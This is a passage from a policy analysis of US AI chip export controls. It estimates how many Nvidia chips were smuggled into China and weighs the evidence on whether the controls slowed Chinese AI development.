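Every row uses the same evidence, yet changing only the detection rate produces almost the whole range of the real model. Even choosing between tax evasion and corporate fraud as the comparison changes the estimate by about 150,000 chips, and neither crime is much like shipping servers through Malaysia.

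Dividing by 25 percent also assumes that for every dollar's worth of known smuggling, three more went undetected. Because Supermicro and Megaspeed dominate the list, this implies several undetected schemes of similar size. But a company that buys billions of dollars' worth of servers attracts attention, so large schemes are probably detected more often than small ones, and the method may exaggerate the total.

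But large cases can take a long time to surface. Agents arrested Greg Lui only after Epoch AI had published its list. If he sent everything that prosecutors allege, his servers would add about 3 percent to the list's total.

### Counting the sellers in China

The resale model multiplies two numbers:

chips sold = number of sellers × chips per seller

In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 sellers of restricted chips and spoke to 25 of them. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. For 2024, Epoch AI used Grunewald and Fist's ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips a year per seller.

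The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips per seller, or roughly 117,000 chips in total. Multiplying the low ends gives about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million.

The number of chips per seller is the weakest input. Grunewald and Fist's average from the news reports was only about 200 chips per seller per year, which would mean 15,000 chips from 75 sellers. They assumed much higher sales because reporters had also heard of single orders for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the biggest dealers may avoid journalists. That is reasonable, but most of the chips in the model therefore come from large dealers, and nobody has measured how many of them there are or how much they sell.

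For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to between 20 and 200 sellers because fewer reporters had counted them. It also allowed for larger dealers between April and July, when the US blocked sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in China in those months, nearly $400 million of it through one dealer. Epoch AI assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could find, and raised the total to include the rest.

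This model gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Combining the two models

Both models are Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a random value for each uncertain input, calculate the total, and repeat this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 90 percent range leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent. Epoch AI averaged the results of the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model because indictments contain specific quantities.

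The combined median, 660,000, is closer to the resale model's 700,000 than to the diversion model's 530,000 because it comes from averaging lopsided distributions. Suppose two models each give 200,000, 500,000 or 1.6 million with equal probability. Each has a median of 500,000. The average of one draw from each has nine equally likely results, and their median is 900,000, because one very high draw can pull up the average.

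Averaging also narrows the range. The combined low end is 290,000, higher than the low end of either model (180,000 and 230,000). This would be justified if the two models' errors were unrelated, but the models share some evidence. Five entries on the diversion list also appear in the resale evidence, and Epoch AI notes that some of the servers the Financial Times found on sale may be the same ones in the Supermicro indictment. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

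### The estimates from CNAS and ChinaTalk

Grunewald and Fist estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90 percent range from under 20,000 to nearly 800,000. Epoch AI estimated 169,000 chips for the same year. Epoch AI's much higher overall figure covers more than one year and counts H100-equivalents instead of chips.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a median estimate of 312,000 smuggled H100-equivalents for 2025 and 452,000 in total.

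| Estimate | 2024, H100-equivalents | 2025, H100-equivalents | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

(The medians for separate years don't add up exactly to the median of the total.)

ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist and treated every chip as an H100. About a third of the chips in their model were A100s, so Epoch AI converts their estimate to 103,000 H100-equivalents. With that conversion, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000. Most of the remaining difference between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's totals comes from 2025, for which Epoch AI assumed that more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells than ChinaTalk did.

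The three estimates all depend on what a few reporters found in mid-2024. ChinaTalk borrowed its 2024 figure and modelled 2025 in a similar way, and Epoch AI's resale model uses the same sellers and sales volumes. Only Epoch AI's list of diversions is a mostly separate source.

The estimates also change with the news. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that a concerted effort would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. Their later estimate for that year was 11 times as high. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 chips to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment.

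Grunewald and Fist may have given too little weight to smuggling by cloud companies that order tens of thousands of chips and send some of them on to China. They modelled this route alongside small shell companies, but gave only about a 20 percent chance that it played a major role in 2024. Prosecutors now describe something similar in the Supermicro case. Three such cloud companies, each buying 30,000 chips and sending on two thirds, would have added 60,000 chips.

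### Malaysia's missing exports

Customs records provide evidence that doesn't depend on dealers or indictments. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is what we would expect if smugglers declared servers as something else when they left Malaysia, and Chinese buyers, who were breaking no Chinese law, declared them correctly.

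Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that in October 2026 Malaysian officers found 30 AI servers worth $12 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, declared as ordinary electronics. In June they had found 72 servers declared as computer components. They link the suspected smuggling network to at least five seizures worth over $25 million, which is less than 1 percent of the gap.

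Trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going. So China can record a server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Singapore. Some servers also contain no restricted chips. Epoch AI therefore says only that the data are "consistent with" smuggling.

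If the whole gap were smuggled AI servers, the number of chips would depend on the price:

- At the price implied by Epoch AI's Supermicro figures, about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, $3.2 billion buys about 180,000.
- At the gray-market price of about $1 million for a server with eight B300s, which TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* takes from an April 2026 Reuters report, it buys about 65,000.

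Either number is large for a single route. It would be between 10 and 27 percent of the 660,000, with the rest going through Thailand, Singapore, Vietnam and other countries. Arrivals in Malaysia are a much poorer guide to smuggling. Taiwan's computer exports there reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 percent in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. But that figure covers all computer systems, Malaysia was building many data centers, and buyers were hurrying to beat the AI Diffusion Rule's deadline.

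### Purchases in public records

C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. One Hong Kong company accounted for $8.7 million of trade in one day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some declarations had no weight or freight cost, or gave suspiciously round values.

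C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. They often bought the chips as part of large contracts for many products, from regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products.

Together these finds are worth about $15 million, roughly a tenth of 1 percent of what 660,000 H100-equivalents would cost. They are good evidence that restricted chips reach China by several routes, but they reveal almost nothing about how many chips get there. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents name, so its totals are minimums, but some of the university purchases may not involve smuggling. One contract was for four A100s, which Chinese companies could have imported legally until October 2022 and kept in stock.

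C4ADS found only that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of hardware into Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware also misreads this finding, saying the hardware went to China.

Military records have similar limits, since they show more about who wants the chips than about how many got through. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) draws on more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traces 374 companies. In about 500 of the records, military units were seeking Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. But the records start in 2019, before the controls, and a request for a chip doesn't prove that anyone delivered it.

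### Data centers in the west, and prices

Bloomberg reported that operators in western China were building dozens of data centers that could hold 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. US officials now think at least that many have already reached China, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (October 2026). Bloomberg's figure was for planned capacity, and operators may not get all the chips they plan for. The officials' view has more weight because they may have seen intelligence, but they spoke anonymously and gave only a minimum. That minimum equals 115,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s and almost 290,000 if they are B200s, so it is consistent with the low end of Epoch AI's estimate and doesn't rule out its median.

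Prices and delivery times suggest a steady supply of smuggled chips in 2024, but they can't be used to estimate how many there were. One order for servers with 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 per chip, while Greg Lui allegedly paid an American manufacturer about $35,000 per chip for H100 servers. A premium of around 40 percent is modest for contraband. Grunewald and Fist also found that smuggled chips arrived within weeks that year.

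All this evidence makes a total above 100,000 H100-equivalents likely. It can't tell us whether the right number is 300,000 or a million.

### What Nvidia has said

For years Nvidia denied that its chips were being smuggled into China or said that the problem was small. In May 2025 Jensen Huang joked that nobody would be putting a Blackwell system in a backpack, according to NDTV Profit's *Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials*. Nvidia later told The Information that it had seen no evidence of smuggling and called such claims "far-fetched", according to Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. In October 2026 a spokesperson acknowledged only "insignificant diversion".

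On 1 December 2026 House members questioned Huang under oath for 11 hours. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who took part, said Huang now agreed that some chips had been diverted to China, according to Engadget's *Jensen Huang admits NVIDIA AI chips were shipped to China*. Two days later Huang told the Senate publicly that smuggling was happening.

Huang's admission confirms that chips are smuggled, but he gave no number. "Insignificant" might be a fair description of their share of Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, but roughly a third of China's. Nvidia also has an interest in a low figure, because a high one would strengthen the case for tighter controls on its customers in Southeast Asia.

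### What would narrow the range

Two pending cases could change the diversion list. Yih-Shyan Liaw's trial, due in March 2027, may show how many of Company-1's servers reached China, and Megaspeed has hired a law firm to count its chips. In the simplified example above, with a 25 percent detection rate, proof that all the Supermicro servers went to China would raise the total by about 110,000 chips, and proof that Megaspeed still has all its chips would lower it by about 180,000.

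One way to measure the share of smuggled chips that authorities detect is to inspect a random sample of buyers in Southeast Asia. If inspectors found 5 percent of the chips missing, and the region had imported 2 million, about 100,000 would be missing in total, including any that no one had reported. To run these inspections, the Bureau of Industry and Security would need a record of who should have which chips. Grunewald and Fist proposed creating one by requiring owners to report serial numbers whenever more than 100 AI servers or similar items change location or owner abroad within three months.

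Investigators could also estimate the detection rate from the serial numbers of smuggled chips in China. If they could trace 50 out of 200 chips to schemes that were already public, the rate would be about 25 percent, provided the 200 were a fair sample. Gigabyte has already used serial numbers to trace the rack in Shanghai. But the numbers are hard to get because the chips are in buildings that American inspectors can't enter.

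## Have the controls slowed China's AI development?

The controls have left China with far fewer AI chips than the United States, and the limits on chipmaking tools and memory are holding back Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia. The effect on Chinese AI models is harder to see, because nobody knows how far they would trail American models without the controls. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly six to nine months behind the best American ones, close to the average gap since 2023.

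### China's share of the world's AI chips

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power run from 5 to 14 percent, depending on which chips they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies lawfully owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, compared with about 25 percent for Google alone, and that China's share had been falling. That count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Working from customs records, Epoch AI later estimated that about 10 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72 percent in the United States. ChinaTalk adds rented chips and estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 14 percent of the world's total, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

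These figures agree better than they seem to. ChinaTalk's estimates for lawfully bought chips and Huawei chips add up to about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, just under 6 percent of the roughly 20 million worldwide. Smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese makers bring the total to 1.8 million, or 9 percent, and rented chips account for the rest of the difference. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk took several inputs from Epoch AI.

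A companion article by Nick Corvino also reached about 2.8 million, starting from the computing power needed to train and run China's models. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 does just under one petaflop of 16-bit arithmetic, so that would equal about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China. The comparison works only if the officials counted 16-bit operations.

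### Which routes the rules left open

ChinaTalk's breakdown also helps to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of poor enforcement. The last column is added here.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share | Why the controls didn't stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100s and AMD chips bought before October 2022 | 63,000 | 2% | There was no general control yet |
| A800s and H800s | 155,000 | 5% | They fitted under the 2022 thresholds |
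| H20s and AMD's MI308s | 245,000 | 9% | They fitted under the 2023 thresholds |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% | The chip rules don't cover domestic sales, but some dies came from TSMC |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% | Enforcement failed |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% | The rules did not cover most rentals until November 2026 |

About half of China's computing power therefore came through purchases and rentals that the rules mostly allowed, and only 16 percent was smuggled. (Epoch AI says smuggled chips are roughly a third of China's total, but its smuggling estimate is higher and its total leaves out rented chips.)

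The row for Chinese companies is the hardest to classify. Huawei accounts for 701,000 of the 904,000, from about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. With two dies in each 910C, these chips would need about 1.9 million dies. That is fewer than TSMC reportedly made in the Sophgo order, so in principle all of the chips could contain dies from Taiwan. If they did, enforcement failures would account for about 41 percent of China's computing power instead of 16 percent. China's own foundries certainly made some of the dies, so the true figure is between the two.

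The rental figure is the least certain, ranging from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Chinese companies now appear able to use these chips for large-scale training, which ChinaTalk had doubted because of the distance. Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers, rents computing power to train its models and prefers overseas providers, according to people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from a nonprofit that works on AI risk, recounts how four engineers flew training data from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, with 15 hard drives in each suitcase, to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

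The 2026 figures will be different. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards just under the limits in 2026 and used them for AI. A card below the 4,800 threshold has at most 0.3 of an H100's computing power, so a million of them would add up to at most 300,000 H100-equivalents, though without the fast links that training needs.

The gap in computing power is larger between individual companies than between countries. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

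### What Huawei can make

Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Taiwanese news site udn. That implies about 750,000 in 2025, nearly four times the maximum of 200,000 that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had forecast to Congress. His forecast, which was used to argue that China had few chips to sell, was far too low, though Huawei may have made some of the extra chips from its stock of TSMC dies.

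Half of the 1.5 million are the new Ascend 950, which delivers about half the performance of an H100, according to Epoch AI. The older 910C does more 16-bit arithmetic, but the 950 is the first Chinese chip to support FP8, an efficient 8-bit format that developers increasingly use. If all the others were 910Cs, at 0.77 of an H100 each, Huawei's output for the year would be about 950,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that this is less than 4 percent of what Nvidia will produce in 2026. By May 2026, BIS had approved American chips with about the same total computing power for China, so those licenses alone could have matched Huawei's output for the year.

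Nvidia's best chip is about four times as powerful as Huawei's, according to the Wall Street Journal, and Epoch AI expects the gap on paper to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, as Nvidia moves to its next generation. Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. At its conference in September 2026, it said it would soon be able to link up to 100,000 Ascend chips into one cluster, and it moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, from late 2027 to early 2027, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. This approach uses more electricity, which China has in abundance, but it also needs more chips, which are in short supply there.

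Huawei has admitted that supply can't keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Three shortages hold it back.

**Chipmaking machines.** The US and Dutch governments have kept the Dutch company ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has to print each layer several times with older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. In 2025, its yield (the share of chips that work) was reportedly below 50 percent at 7 nanometres, compared with 90 percent for TSMC, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). At 5 nanometres, Asia Society puts SMIC's costs 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's and its yield at about a third.

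Only about 16 percent of the AI chips Huawei made in 2026 used Chinese-made memory, according to 80,000 Hours. The rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Epoch AI calls memory the key bottleneck and estimates that without foreign supplies, Huawei's output could fall to about 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028, mostly because Nvidia's output is growing fast.

Nvidia's programming software is twelve years older than Huawei's, which developers often call unstable and poorly documented. In DeepSeek's own tests, Huawei's 910C chip reached about 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100, compared with 76 percent on paper.

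DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Chinese AI chips are two years behind American ones, that their hardware and software are fine, and that the problem from 2026 to 2028 is making enough of them. He expects the shortage to ease noticeably in about five years. Liang is trying to raise money for a company that plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia, so he has reason to sound confident about the hardware. His account of the shortage is more persuasive because it doesn't help him.

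### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from under 10 percent in 2020 to 41 percent in 2025, while Nvidia's share of the market fell from over 95 percent to under 60 percent, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, a personal newsletter. By May 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's share at zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026.

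Market share is a poor measure of progress because it rises when a rival has to leave the market, even if no one makes more chips. But Huawei's output has also grown, and Chinese foundries plan to raise production of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030.

The controls have probably both helped and hindered China's chip industry. By barring the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, BIS gave Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, and who still asked for 3.4 million American chips in 2026. DeepSeek then gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to its V4 model, and such cooperation improves Huawei's software. But the controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* similarly concludes that the restrictions on chipmaking tools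 significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking, while the restrictions on chips had mixed results.

Demand from new customers seems so far to have raised Huawei's prices more than its output. The price of one version of the Ascend 950 rose by about 20 percent in the spring, and Huawei later raised the price of the training version by 60 percent, citing a shortage of components. Higher prices pay for new factories, so the effect on output could be larger by 2030.

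Beijing wanted its own chips before the controls. A 2017 government plan for AI named hardware as one of China's weaknesses, and Asia Society argues that the controls forced Chinese companies onto worse chips at a critical time but did not create the drive for self-reliance. According to the Wall Street Journal, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has since warned large AI companies that anyone refusing to use Chinese chips was a traitor, and officials took offence when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that China would only get Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. Beijing would probably keep pressing companies to use Chinese chips even if Washington lifted the controls.

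### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The usual way to measure the gap is to look backwards. In the newsletter *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 asks how long ago the leader had the laggard's current performance. Estimating how long the laggard will need to match today's best performance requires a forecast.

The best Chinese models in late 2026 score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found the same lag on tests of hacking skill for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu). In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) thinks the gap may reach nine months. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with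 a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

Other rankings moved a great deal in 2026:

- In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. By September it was ninth, behind newer American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).
- In September, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on a set of tests called LiveBench, against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, as Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports.
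- In late November, the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. That is a gap of 28 percent.

The gaps of 3 percent in September and 28 percent in November come from different tests, so they don't show that China fell behind by a factor of nine in two months. A percentage gap depends on how many of a test's questions both models can already answer, so an easier test shows a smaller gap. It also depends on release dates, because developers in each country release a new model every few months and the gap is smallest just after a Chinese release. The backward measure is better because it expresses the gap in months, though it also fluctuates with release dates.

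Chinese models are also cheap, though low prices aren't unique to China. In a test for Bloomberg Businessweek, seven models built the same online coffee shop. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), the job cost $11.91 with the Chinese model Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, but OpenAI's budget model did it for $4.35, close to the $4.08 for Alibaba's model.

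### What DeepSeek's results show

People who argue that the controls failed usually cite DeepSeek. In January 2025 its R1 model came close to the best American models, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, the model R1 is built on, cost about $6 million, a figure that excludes earlier experiments.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which the 2022 rule allowed, so V3 is good evidence that the 2022 thresholds were badly drawn. It is much weaker evidence about the October 2023 rule, which banned the H800, because DeepSeek was using chips from before that ban.

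Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's success to better use of memory and to synthetic training data, not to having the most advanced chips. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, testified to Congress in April 2026 that Chinese developers focus on efficiency partly because they lack computing power and capital, and partly because of Beijing's priorities. The controls may therefore have pushed Chinese developers to find some of these methods sooner. However, DeepSeek publishes its methods, and American companies can use them on far more chips. Efficiency reduces the number of chips a given model needs, but a company with ten times as many chips still gets a better model from the same method.

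DeepSeek has had mixed results with Chinese chips. Its use of Huawei chips delayed the training of one model in 2025, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its V4 model runs well on Huawei chips, but running a finished model is easier than training one. In September 2026, Inc. Russia reported that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train on Nvidia chips.

### What Chinese developers say about chip shortages

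The most direct evidence of the controls' effect on models comes from the companies themselves, and nearly all of it is recent, including Liang's remarks to investors. In November 2026, Tencent said its model training would slow, and Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly until its own chips could fill the gap, according to The Straits Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen*.

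People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects 12 months or more between major releases, instead of six, if it loses all its overseas computing power. Capacity inside China couldn't make up the difference. The same people estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has also scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Information, and is looking for capacity in Europe.

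Z.ai's GLM-5.5, planned for November, is already late, and one person said the new American rule could delay it into 2027. The same person blamed part of the existing delay on American companies' efforts to prevent distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance.

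These companies are describing what they expect the November 2026 rule to do, not what earlier rules did. Moonshot also assumes in its forecast that all foreign capacity will be lost, but the rule requires a license only above about 750 H100s, and BIS will decide on licenses case by case. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the effect to vary by company, since Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centers than others.

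A developer that is about to lose half its release schedule was getting a lot of its training capacity from abroad. This suggests that the earlier rules hurt these companies much less than they would have if the rental gap had been closed.

### Why it is hard to establish cause

No one can observe how China's AI development would have gone if the country had been able to buy any chip, and several things make the available evidence hard to interpret.

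Chinese buyers usually had enough warning of new controls to stockpile. They bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year those chips were legal to export, and they had four weeks to buy memory before the December 2024 controls applied. A rule therefore starts to constrain them only when their stockpiles run low or become outdated.

Export controls affect AI models only after a delay. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 14 months after BIS banned the export to China of the chips it was trained on. Most 2026 models reflect chips that companies bought or rented in 2024 and 2025, and any effect of the November 2026 rule will appear in 2027 models.

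Chinese companies also have less money. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they might have bought far fewer chips than the Americans even in a free market. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, adds that Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. She also writes that researchers have less freedom to try out ideas where chips are short, so the controls may have caused part of the talent problem. In her view, China is limited by its supply of advanced chips and memory, not by electricity, data or talent.

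China's lag behind the United States is not in itself evidence that the controls work, because countries with free access to Nvidia's chips trail it too. Every leading model since 2023 on Epoch AI's index has been American. France could buy all the H100s it wanted, but a model that the French company Mistral released in May 2025 scored 135 on the index, below the 139 of DeepSeek's R1, released that January.

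It will be harder in 2027 to tell how much the controls have slowed China's AI development. The rule on remote access, defences against distillation and Beijing's own limits on imports all tightened within about a year of each other, so if Chinese models fall further behind, any of these could be the reason.

### Attempts to measure the effect

Few studies try to measure the effect of the controls directly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper that argues against deregulating AI in the name of competition, cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that the controls hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents, which fits the argument that controls spur a rival's industry. But thirty companies is a small sample, and spending and patents measure effort more than results. A company that has lost its best supplier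 has to spend more on research just to replace what it used to buy. The study also doesn't cover AI models.

Another approach is to compare China's actual lag with the lag its computing power would predict. According to 80,000 Hours, citing unnamed researchers, the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China, which alone implies a lag of about 13 months. The actual lag is about half that. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which helps Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips would.

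These figures fit a simple rule in which every doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months:

lag = 13 months × log₂(compute ratio) ÷ 4

Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Quadrupling China's chips would be two doublings, or 6.5 months, which is half of 13. The rule also gives a rough idea of what individual controls are worth:

- If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips, their total would fall from about 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million, and they would fall about two months further behind.
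- If the 1.5 million H20s that China bought had been H100s, its total would be 1.3 million higher, and the lag would be a little under two months shorter.

This is only an illustration. It treats computing power as the only difference between the two countries, and buyers would have ordered fewer H100s than H20s because H100s cost more. It mainly shows that even large changes in China's chip supply move the predicted lag by only a few months. That is less than the measured gap has varied since 2023, so the benchmarks might not reveal a real effect of that size.

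Enforcement is easier to measure. After Malaysia began to require permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. Smugglers may have moved to other routes such as Thailand, and lower demand could explain some of the fall, so the permits may have reduced smuggling by less than that. Still, the fall was large, and it followed one modest measure by a government that isn't enforcing its own ban.

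### The case that the controls worked

Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticised the H200 approvals, makes this case in an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. He treats Huawei's weakness as evidence that the controls are working, not as a reason to relax them. He estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. China's share of the world's computing power fell while its companies were trying hard to buy more, and its developers name chips as their main constraint. When the rental loophole narrowed, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai expected delays within days.

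On this view, the models kept up only because gaps in the rules and their enforcement gave developers access to H800s, rented chips and smuggled chips, and because of distillation, which chip controls could not stop. That is a fair reading of the table above, but it means that the controls, as they operated, did less than their supporters hoped.

The argument depends on several assumptions. Without controls, Chinese companies would have had to find the money for many more Nvidia chips, and Beijing would have had to let them buy the chips, which in 2026 it mostly did not. Nvidia would have had to supply them even though it couldn't meet demand from American customers. The extra chips would then have had to produce better models, and a few additional months of lead would have to matter. A six-month lead matters far more when AI is improving rapidly.

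### The case that they failed or backfired

The opposing argument is that after four years of controls, Chinese models are as close to American ones as they were in 2023. China's cheapest models compete with American ones for American customers, and SemiAnalysis finds that open models, many of them Chinese, take half as long to catch up with each new generation of closed ones. The controls have also given Huawei a protected home market and Chinese developers a reason to fix its software.

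The controls have cost American companies money. Nvidia had to write down its stocks of the H20 and has lost nearly all of China's AI chip market, where its share was once more than 90 percent. Morgan Stanley expects that market to be worth $67 billion or more by 2030. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, also points to the cost of compliance, and notes that foreign companies can take the business when American rules are stricter than those of allies. After the November 2026 rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the Financial Times, so the cost now extends beyond China.

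That loss is easy to overstate. Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter already exceeds Morgan Stanley's forecast for the whole Chinese market in 2030. Amazon has said it won't have enough computing power for its customers in 2026 or 2027, so an American buyer usually takes a chip that China can't have. Lost sales will start to matter when Nvidia can make more chips than the rest of the world wants. Since late 2025, Beijing's reluctance has cost Nvidia more sales to China than Washington's rules have.

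Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) argued that AI progress had levelled off, so strict controls might achieve little while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. Its main assumption is that AI is improving slowly, in which case a lead of a few months would be worth little compared with the lost market. But Kimi K3 fell from third place to ninth in two months because several companies had released better models, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau.

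The case also assumes that the gap would have been no smaller without the controls. A steady gap of about seven months is equally consistent with controls that did nothing and controls that cancelled out China's gains from distillation and better methods. The backfire argument assumes that Beijing would have been content to keep buying from Nvidia, but its plans for its own chips predate the controls.

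Triolo and Chan both think the next real evidence will come from models trained entirely on Chinese chips. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs close to the level of leading Western developers. Chan expects the gap to widen in the short term, but he expects China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.
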